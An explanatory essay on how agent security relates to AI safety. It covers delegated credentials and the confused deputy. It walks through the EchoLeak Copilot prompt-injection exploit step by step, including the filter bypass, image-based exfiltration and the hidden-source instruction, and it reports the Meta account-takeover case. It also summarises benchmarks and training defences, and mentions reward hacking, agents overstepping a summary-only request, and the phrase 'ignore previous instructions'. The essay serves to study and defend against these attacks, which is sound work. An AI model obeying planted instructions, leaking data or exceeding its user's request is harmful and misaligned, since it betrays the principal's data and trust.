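# Agent security and AI safety: how the two relate and where they come apart

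## What agent security and AI safety each ask

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its output becomes actions such as sending email, running code or spending money. People and companies give agents passwords, keys and permissions, and agents sometimes leak, delete or buy things against their owners' wishes. Researchers in two fields study these failures. Agent security is a branch of computer security that deals with who may do what through an agent and how an attacker could misuse that access. AI safety covers whether an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it want, and how to prevent serious harm if it does not.

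Agent security and AI safety are linked by the claim that the failures of today's agents are an early, small version of the problem of keeping far more capable AI systems aligned with human wishes and under human control. This claim is hard to assess. If it is right, a leaked mailbox or a deleted database is useful evidence about that larger problem. Otherwise, engineers could fix every such failure and learn little about it.

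### How an agent works

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes collecting 211 definitions of "agent" before settling on the definition that a large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, reads that text, carries out any tool request in it and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or another stopping condition applies.

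Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of this loop as a formula:

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the model and aₜ is the action it picks at step t. The user's request is p, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of every earlier action and its result, and Mₜ is the agent's memory, including anything stored from past sessions. The ~ means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. A web page that the agent has read becomes part of Trₜ₋₁, so it can influence the next action much as the user's own words do. The formula doesn't include permissions, which determine whether an action succeeds after the model has chosen it.

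### Following one request

Suppose Ana asks an agent to "book my travel" for a conference in Lisbon. Ana is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The harness passes her request to the model along with a list of tools: her calendar, a flight search, her email and a payment service. The model first requests her calendar entries for that week.

The calendar service will not release those without authorization. Ana could give the agent her password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains why that is a bad idea. The outside program has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. Ana can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other program that uses it. Anyone who breaks into the program also gets everything the password protects.

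OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that stands for particular rights over a particular period. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software asks for permission to read Ana's calendar and sends her to an authorization server, a login service that the calendar trusts.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
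3. The server gives the software proof of her approval, which the software exchanges for a token.
4. The software presents the token to the calendar service, which checks it and returns the entries.
5. The harness adds the entries to what the model sees, and the model makes its next request, perhaps a search for flights.

The token is a delegated credential, which is a password, key or token that lets an agent act with its principal's rights. Its scope is the actions and data it authorises, in this case reading one calendar. The same steps can give the agent tokens for Ana's email and her payment account. After a few more turns of the loop, the agent has bought a flight, reserved a room and emailed her the itinerary.

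Agents already use OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as the primary means of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. But OAuth does not fit agents well. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it was designed for cases where a person is present to consent and rights pass only once, from one program to one service. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged end up either letting the agent reuse the person's token, so that nobody can later tell the agent's actions from the person's, or giving the agent a long-lived key with very broad access. Agents also pass work to other agents. If Ana's agent gives the hotel search to a second agent, her rights have to pass a second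 time, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth does not handle such chains efficiently.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) points out that clicking a button clearly records what a user agreed to, whereas an agent has to infer from loose instructions how far its authority goes. If Ana tells an agent to "book my travel", it can't tell from that instruction whether she would accept a non-refundable fare.

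### Limiting what an agent can do

The classic advice on access is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also recommended that a system refuse access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that allows everything except a list of exceptions may go unnoticed.

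The developer of an ordinary app can work out in advance what permissions the app needs, but an agent has no fixed job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be allowed only to open that page and write in that comment box. Nobody can write that rule until the user has typed the task, and the next request may need a different one.

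Asking the user for permission each time also works poorly. South warns that people faced with thousands of requests will start approving them by reflex, while approving everything in advance conflicts with least privilege. Booth and colleagues put the problem to the public as an open question. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys some attempted solutions, including tokens whose scope depends on how well each permission matches the meaning of the task, and signed credentials that cover only specific operations.

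Another way to limit damage is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to confine what an agent's actions can affect. *AI Injection Attacks*, a 2025 blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on browser security, points out that an agent in a sandbox without the user's data or accounts could not do much harm, but it also could not book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a reminder.

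These limits matter because agents read text from strangers. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, written for Perplexity, a company that runs agents commercially, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to language models being unable to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. In their example, a web page contains hidden instructions for a browsing agent to read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to an attacker. Any hotel site that Ana's agent visits could contain similar instructions.

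Agents need some of the instructions they read, so stripping them all out would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a tool's documentation is useful only because it changes what the agent does. Siu and colleagues therefore define the attack by its context. They count planted text as prompt injection when the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority over it and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

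### The confused deputy

Security engineers have a much older name for an agent in this position. A program is a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its rights gets it to use them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler write these to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

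SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file named BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a valid licence and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL specifically, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and the engineers would have to revise the compiler whenever they added another. The rules for opening files had been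 growing this way for some time. Each change either opened a hole in some secure program by adding a permission or broke a working one by adding a restriction. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He said the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare had authorized it to write statistics and the user had authorized it to write output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Tymshare patched the system so that a program could switch between its two authorities, and a request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the patch did not extend easily to rights over things other than files.

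Hardy preferred a different design built on capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket to STAT, and the user would give it a ticket to the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without a ticket to BILL could not give the compiler one.

### What AI safety asks

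Researchers ask whether AI models have something like goals, and what those goals are, because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, and the result may differ from what they intended. Nobody at Tymshare had reason to ask this about the compiler, which programmers had written directly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately directs the AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include even biases that a model has picked up in training and does not try to hide. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the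 line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

For agents at work, it is more useful to define misalignment somewhat more widely, as when a model pursues aims or uses means that its principal did not intend and would reject. Reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend, often fits this definition. For example, a coding agent scored on passing tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the faulty program. An agent overreaches when it knowingly goes beyond its scope, for instance by using a password it found while looking for something else.

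Shah and colleagues want developers to train models that do not pursue the wrong aims, and also to prepare in case the training fails. They call this backup control, which means measures meant to prevent harm even if the model's aims are wrong. They take much of it from computer security, and recommend that developers treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", restrict what it can access and monitor what it does.

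Security researchers recommend much the same remedies without any theory of the model's aims. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it useful to train a model to resist attacks, but not enough, because attackers have always found workarounds. If a model correctly denies improper access 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%. The researchers also want firm limits outside the model. This agreement on remedies is probably the best reason to take the claim about early, small versions seriously.

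The claim also requires small failures to resemble large ones in relevant ways. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm that would affect humanity as a whole, and they note that nobody can wait to see such harm before deciding how to prevent it. They also assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. If so, developers could test their defences on weaker systems first, and lessons from today's agents might also apply to later systems. But many agent failures involve an outside attacker and a model with no contrary aims of its own, and some researchers doubt that security thinking suits AI safety.

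### Two questions for every case

Two questions help to show which problem a given failure belongs to:

- **The permission question:** Would a permission rule the owner could have written in advance have stopped this?
- **The aims question:** Would a model that shared the owner's aims, with the same permissions, have avoided it?

Anyone can write a rule against an accident after it happens. So a rule counts for the permission question only if the owner had some reason to write it beforehand and the agent could still have done its job under it. A ban on sending email would keep Ana's agent from leaking her calendar by email, but it would also stop the agent from sending her the itinerary.

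The aims question keeps the permissions fixed and changes only what the model is trying to do. Answering it takes care, because good aims do not guarantee good judgement. An honest new employee may pay a forged invoice, and an agent that wants only what Ana wants may follow a planted instruction because it mistakes the instruction for hers. Better aims would not have prevented that mistake. If the agent understands that Ana would object and goes ahead anyway, the fault lies in its aims or in the means it is willing to use. An outsider may struggle to tell these situations apart, because both can leave the same log entries.

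A failure is an ordinary security problem if a permission rule would have stopped it but better aims in the agent would not. A failure that only better aims would have stopped points to misalignment. Sometimes either remedy would have been enough, as when an agent knowingly misuses a key it never needed, and AI control is designed for such cases. Sometimes neither would have helped, because the agent needed its permissions and used them badly in good faith.

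A tighter permission would have prevented the loss at Tymshare but not fixed the underlying flaw. The engineers could have applied least privilege by letting the compiler write on its own authority to STAT and to no other file in SYSX, which would have saved the billing information. But a user could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. Preventing that required a system that could tie each permission to the purpose it was granted for, and Tymshare's operating system could not express such a rule.

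A compiler has no aims, so to ask about aims we have to imagine a clerk or a model in its place that holds the same licence and sincerely wants what Tymshare wants. A clerk who knew what BILL contained, and that this user should not be writing to it, would refuse. But with only a file name and a routine request, the clerk would have little reason to refuse, since some requests to write in SYSX could be proper. Good aims alone would not have protected the file, which makes this a security failure.

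Unlike the compiler, an agent can read a name like BILL and hesitate, but it is also easier to mislead. The user at Tymshare could supply only a file name, whereas a stranger who writes to Ana can give her agent whole paragraphs of instructions in the same language she uses.

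## An email that made Microsoft's Copilot leak its user's data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found that they could steal confidential data from a company by emailing one of its employees. The email contained instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, so the employee did not have to open it or click on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

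### What Copilot could read

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise recent emails or find information about a project, Copilot searches the employee's working data for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The places it searches include the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to the researchers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

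Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, and it takes questions only from people inside the organisation. But any outsider who knew the employee's address could send them an email, and Copilot searched the employee's mailbox.

Copilot had few ways to act on what it read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, points out that Copilot could not even send an email by itself. It mostly displayed answers on the employee's screen, so the researchers who devised the attack had to find a way to get data out through an answer.

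### From the inbox to the attacker

The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the attacker's email. Such searches often match passages by meaning, so a short email on one subject would match only a few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many routine office subjects and repeated their instructions in each. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

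Published accounts differ on this step. Goldman (2025), in the *Fortune* article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, says Copilot scans email in the background. Reddy and Gujral say the email takes effect only once the employee asks something, which fits Ravia's description of the search. So the researchers' term for the attack, "zero-click", seems to mean that the employee only had to use Copilot normally.

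Microsoft had several safeguards against this kind of attack. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checked incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The instructions asked for a link to the attacker's server, with the most sensitive information available written into the web address. A server can record every address requested from it, so the attacker would receive the data as soon as anything opened the link.

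Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common format. Such a link would work only if the employee clicked it, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead, because a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page. The browser would load images only from sites Microsoft had approved, but these included a Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request. The researchers used that service to reach their own server.

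The email also included an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. The attacker could get only what was in the model's context at that moment, such as the documents Copilot had just retrieved, the earlier conversation, and the names of the user and the organisation.

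### The fix and the question of harm

Aim spent about three months studying how Copilot worked before reporting the flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May and deployed a full fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the five months Microsoft took were "on the (very) high side". He said some of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them.

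Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside text. They also mention reports that customers can restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft told Goldman that it was adding more layers of protection but did not describe them.

There is no public evidence that EchoLeak harmed a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that the company said nobody had yet exploited the flaw. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), a public database, also lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders would find these statements hard to check, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the researchers had designed the email to leave no sign in Copilot's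 answer.

The same record contains two severity scores out of 10, a 9.3 from Microsoft and a 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft's scorers judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the security authority of the flawed component, while the database's scorers disagreed.

EchoLeak had no known victims, so it is better described as a demonstration on a live product than as the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is what Reddy and Gujral call it. The basic method was not new. Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the disclosure that researchers had already shown similar thefts in a dozen products, though in those the user had to click a link. He expects the same flaw in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Copilot has had at least one similar problem since.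 Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another injection flaw that could disclose information to an outsider. Microsoft says it has fully fixed that flaw.

### Meta's support assistant

In 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over thousands of Instagram accounts, without needing to hide any text. Meta had announced the assistant the previous December and, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, promised to make account recovery "faster and simpler". In a March blog post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Meta also said that its AI could prevent takeovers by noticing combinations of changes that would each look harmless to a human reviewer.

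Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes the method based on a video that hackers circulated. The attacker used an internet connection that appeared to be near the account owner's home, requested a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. When the attacker asked it to link the account to a new email address, the assistant sent a one-time code to that address. The attacker could use the code to set a new password.

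Hackers used the method to post pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. According to Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May.

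Reports conflict on whether a second login step, such as a code sent by text message, protected people. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that attackers bypassed it entirely. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on accounts with this protection. The hackers' account is probably better evidence, since they had little reason to understate what they could do.

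Some commentators think the missing safeguard was a human worker. Stack Overflow's opinion article *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a support worker would have sensed a problem when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email, and refused. The author thinks companies have always left part of their security to such workers' discretion instead of writing it into software, so they lose that part when an agent replaces the worker.

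Meta blames a software bug. Its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that because of a bug in a separate piece of code, the system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account. If so, Meta had intended software to make this check, and had not simply relied on human discretion and then removed it. Human staff might have caught some of the thefts, particularly of famous accounts, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support employees into giving them access.

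Meta disabled the assistant, removed the code that let it reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem solved.

### Permissions and aims in the two cases

A permission rule could have stopped EchoLeak, but it would have had to cover more than which files Copilot could read, because an assistant can't answer questions about a project without reading the project's files. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should never use email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, and they write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design". This rule would also make Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks where a project stands may need to know what a new client wrote that morning.

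A stricter limit on what leaves the system would interfere less with Copilot's work, because Copilot could do nearly all of it without its answers ever causing a browser or a Microsoft service to contact an unapproved address. Microsoft had reason to write this rule in advance, since it had already written most of it and left a gap for the Teams service. So the answer to the permission question is yes, but only Microsoft could have acted on it. The companies whose data was at risk depended on the rule but could not write or inspect it. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

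It is harder to say whether better aims would have prevented the leak, but on their own they probably would not have. A model that shared the employee's aims would still have had to recognise that it was sending company secrets to a stranger. The researchers had written the email to look like ordinary office instructions, and a well-meaning new assistant might have complied. Two of the instructions should have looked suspicious, though. One was to put the most sensitive information into a web address, and the other was to conceal where the request came from. A careful person would probably have stopped at either one, but that takes good judgement as well as good aims. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model recognised the requests as something the employee would reject.

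Meta's case is simpler. Stack Overflow's article gives the missing rule in two lines of code. Before changing a recovery address, the program checks that the person in the session owns the account, using login information that nothing typed in the chat can alter. But people who need account recovery often can't log in, and some have also lost access to the email address on file. A strict rule would turn away some of the people the assistant was supposed to help, unless they could prove who they were in another way. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device that Meta has already verified. Meta evidently intended to have some check of this kind, so it could have written this rule in advance.

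Better aims would have done little to protect most of the 20,225 people. A model with exactly Meta's aims would try to help owners and turn away thieves, but both can type the same message, and the attackers had also faked the right location. According to the Stack Overflow article, a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. This may be an overstatement, since a wary model might have questioned a request to change the email address of a White House account. A single conversation about an ordinary account would give it much less reason for suspicion. The clearest warning was that the same sensitive action was repeated across thousands of unrelated accounts, a pattern Meta could have looked for in its records.

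By these two tests, both cases are ordinary security failures.

### Is prompt injection an alignment failure?

This verdict is debatable in Copilot's case. When Copilot followed the instructions in the attacker's email, it collected secrets for a stranger, which no employee would have approved of. For that one answer, the agent stopped serving its principal, which fits the broad definition of misalignment.

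Siu and colleagues build something close to this view into their framework for agent security. They consider an agent's action secure only if it meets four conditions at once:

- **Task alignment:** the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised.
- **Action alignment:** the particular action serves that objective.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions came from an authenticated source.
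- **Data isolation:** information flows only where permissions allow.

An agent that obeys planted text fails on both action alignment and source authorisation, so these security researchers define the attack partly in terms of "alignment". Arguably, knowing whose wishes count is also part of serving someone well. Gruss compares today's agents to "a person that does everything he reads". An employer could not trust such a person with confidential files, even if he wanted to help.

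Other researchers describe the same event without mentioning the model's aims. Ravia compares Copilot to a program that runs with high privileges even when someone with low privileges starts it. Hardy's compiler was in the same position. Microsoft's vulnerability record classes EchoLeak as a form of injection, a category that also includes old attacks on databases. Willison's three ingredients all describe how a system is connected. A kinder model with the same connections would still have trouble telling which text came from its user. Reddy and Gujral report changes to the text Copilot receives and the sources it may use, but mention no change to the model.

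The Meta case shows why it matters to keep these ideas separate. It does not fit Siu and colleagues' definitions of prompt injection well, although The Decoder calls it one "at its core". They say that a direct prompt injection occurs when an authorised user gives instructions that conflict with higher-ranking ones, such as the developer's. By Meta's account, the assistant was doing what its developers had designed it to do. The failure was that the system let a person act on someone else's account. The assistant would have taken the same steps for the real owner, and Meta would have been happy with the result. Calling the assistant "misaligned" is not useful, because its alignment would then depend on whether the owner or a thief was typing.

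Copilot's behaviour fits the word better, because leaking secrets and hiding the source is bad for the employee no matter who requests it. But it is still unclear whether the fault lay in the model's dispositions or in the information it had. One test would be to repeat the attack with the outsider's text clearly marked and a notice to the model that the employee had not approved any instructions in it. If the model then ignored the email's instructions, the original failure was mainly due to missing information about who wrote them. If it interpreted the marking correctly and still leaked the data, alignment researchers would have good reason to count the case as an alignment failure. EchoLeak can't settle this because, as Gruss complained, agents take in trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process".

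If we call prompt injection an alignment failure, then training a model to ignore outsiders' instructions counts as making it better aligned. That is true in a limited sense, and the training would make agents safer to use. But a model could ignore every instruction from an outsider and still pursue aims of its own that its principal would reject, and no experiment with planted emails would reveal those aims.

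## Two defences against planted instructions

Developers can protect an agent from planted instructions by training the model to ignore commands from strangers. They can also assume that some of those commands will get through, and build the surrounding software to restrict what the agent can do, so that obeying them does little harm. Training is also the main tool of AI alignment, while restriction comes from computer security, so the limits of each defence give some indication of how far the two fields overlap.

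### The AgentDojo benchmark

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that researchers have since used to test both approaches. Its four simulated settings are an office with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. The benchmark has 97 tasks that a user might set, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 goals that an attacker might have, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

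In each case, the agent receives the user's task, and the attacker's instructions are in something it will read during the task, such as an email or a web page. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see what the agent did. The researchers chose not to use another language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

They report three figures for each agent:

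- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. In 2024 the models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

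One of the most effective defences in the original tests limited the agent's tools. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chose which tools the task needed and lost access to the rest, so an agent asked to summarise emails could not send any. With this defence, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases, compared with nearly half for similar attacks on an undefended GPT-4o. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Removing tools also can't prevent an attack that only changes the agent's answer. For example, a hotel's web page could tell Ana's agent to recommend that hotel, which would require no extra tools.

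### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise instructions by their source. The developer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text returned by tools, such as web pages, ranks lowest. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore or refuse it. For example, if a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user can ask it to speak Spanish but can't order it to sell a car for a dollar.

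The researchers generated training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put them at different ranks. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. Some of these examples came from another model, which they rewarded for writing web results that confused the target model.

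The researchers compared the trained model with one that had similar training but none of these examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they deliberately left out of training. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers trained it to ignore every instruction found on a web page or in a tool's output, which is too strict for an agent that has to learn from a tool's documentation. They also expected strong attacks to keep working. The later *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses more ranks, five in all, and its training penalises more serious violations more heavily.

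The training method in *SecAlign* (2024) is simpler. The researchers take an instruction with some data and add an unrelated instruction to the data. In one example, the user asks for a Python function, and the data describes a function that checks whether a number is prime, followed by "Do dinosaurs exist?" A good answer provides the function and a bad one discusses dinosaurs. The training, called preference optimization, makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Nobody has to grade the answers, because software builds each example and the added instruction is already known. In about a tenth of the examples, the added text also imitates the markers that separate instructions from data.

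*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies a version of this training to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the model's utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5%. The gain in utility is surprising, but Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same with some simple defences, presumably because these drew the model's attention back to the user's request. *PromptArmor* (2025), by contrast, leaves SecAlign out of its comparison because SecAlign did poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks. This may refer to the original version, which *Meta-SecAlign* also reports to be less useful than the new one.

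The newest models do even better, at least on attacks of this kind. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

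Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark may lack the attacks that would work on it. They also found that Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, and suspect that it associated features of AgentDojo with attacks. If so, its low rate may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

### When the trained model sent more emails

An agent can ignore obvious injections and still do things its user never asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (May 2026) tested this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, using an email assistant that could read messages and send replies. They generated 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In the "authority-asserting" version, the clause falsely claimed that someone had already approved a reply from the assistant, for example under company policy.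 In the neutral version, it said only that an automated reply would be fine.

Before the assistant saw each email, its user made one of two requests. In the restrictive request, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In the permissive request, the user asked it to reply where needed. The researchers ran the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and on SecAlign-70B, the version trained to resist injections. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

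| Model | Restrictive request, neutral email | Restrictive request, authority-asserting email | Permissive request, neutral email | Permissive request, authority-asserting email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The model trained for security overstepped far more often than the one it was built from when given the restrictive request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest two possible reasons. SecAlign-70B may have learned to resist only text that looks like an injection, and these emails contained no phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Or it may have been trained on the assumption that outside text never justifies an action. That would conflict with this experiment's developer prompt, which told the assistant to send emails when appropriate, without asking the user first.

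The false claims of authority raised the sending rate by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign, while the gap between the two models was more than 34 points. So the experiment is better evidence that these models disregard the limits implied by a user's request than that they believe forged approvals. It tested only one kind of assistant, one developer's prompt and two closely related models, so it can't show that injection training generally has this effect.

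The same researchers then tried 4,300 injections written by people, which were closer to the attacks SecAlign was trained on. Neither model sent an email. But when told to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A model trained to ignore planted text may also fail to warn its user about it.

A simple permission rule would have prevented the unwanted emails, because an assistant asked only for a summary does not need a tool for sending email. Clearer instructions can help too. In another of their experiments, an email thread contained a task the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. So part of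 the problem was missing information about what the user wanted, though GPT-5.2 sometimes broke the limit even when it was explicit.

### Why a low failure rate is not enough

A success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

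1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If p is 1.9%, it is about 85%. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, with no successful attacks in 949 cases, but Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails, which costs very little, would almost certainly succeed at least once.

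An agent that makes a harmless mistake in one task out of 100 may still be worth using. But in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers seek out the failures.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent rejects an email, it may reject 100 copies of it for the same reason, and the formula then overstates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula predicts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of attacker on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacking model wrote an email, a second model explained why it had failed, and the attacker revised it. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker could send three series of up to 15 emails.

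The researchers' original emails had worked in 0.67% of scenarios. If each of the 45 attempts had been that likely to work, independently of the others, the attacker would have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios. The actual figure was 96.7%. Repetition explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time. The attacker knew the assistant's instructions, and the researchers had advised it to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email it should not have sent, which would often do little damage. But the result shows how poorly a fixed set of emails predicts what a determined attacker can achieve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly got around defences that train or prompt a model to keep instructions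 and data apart.

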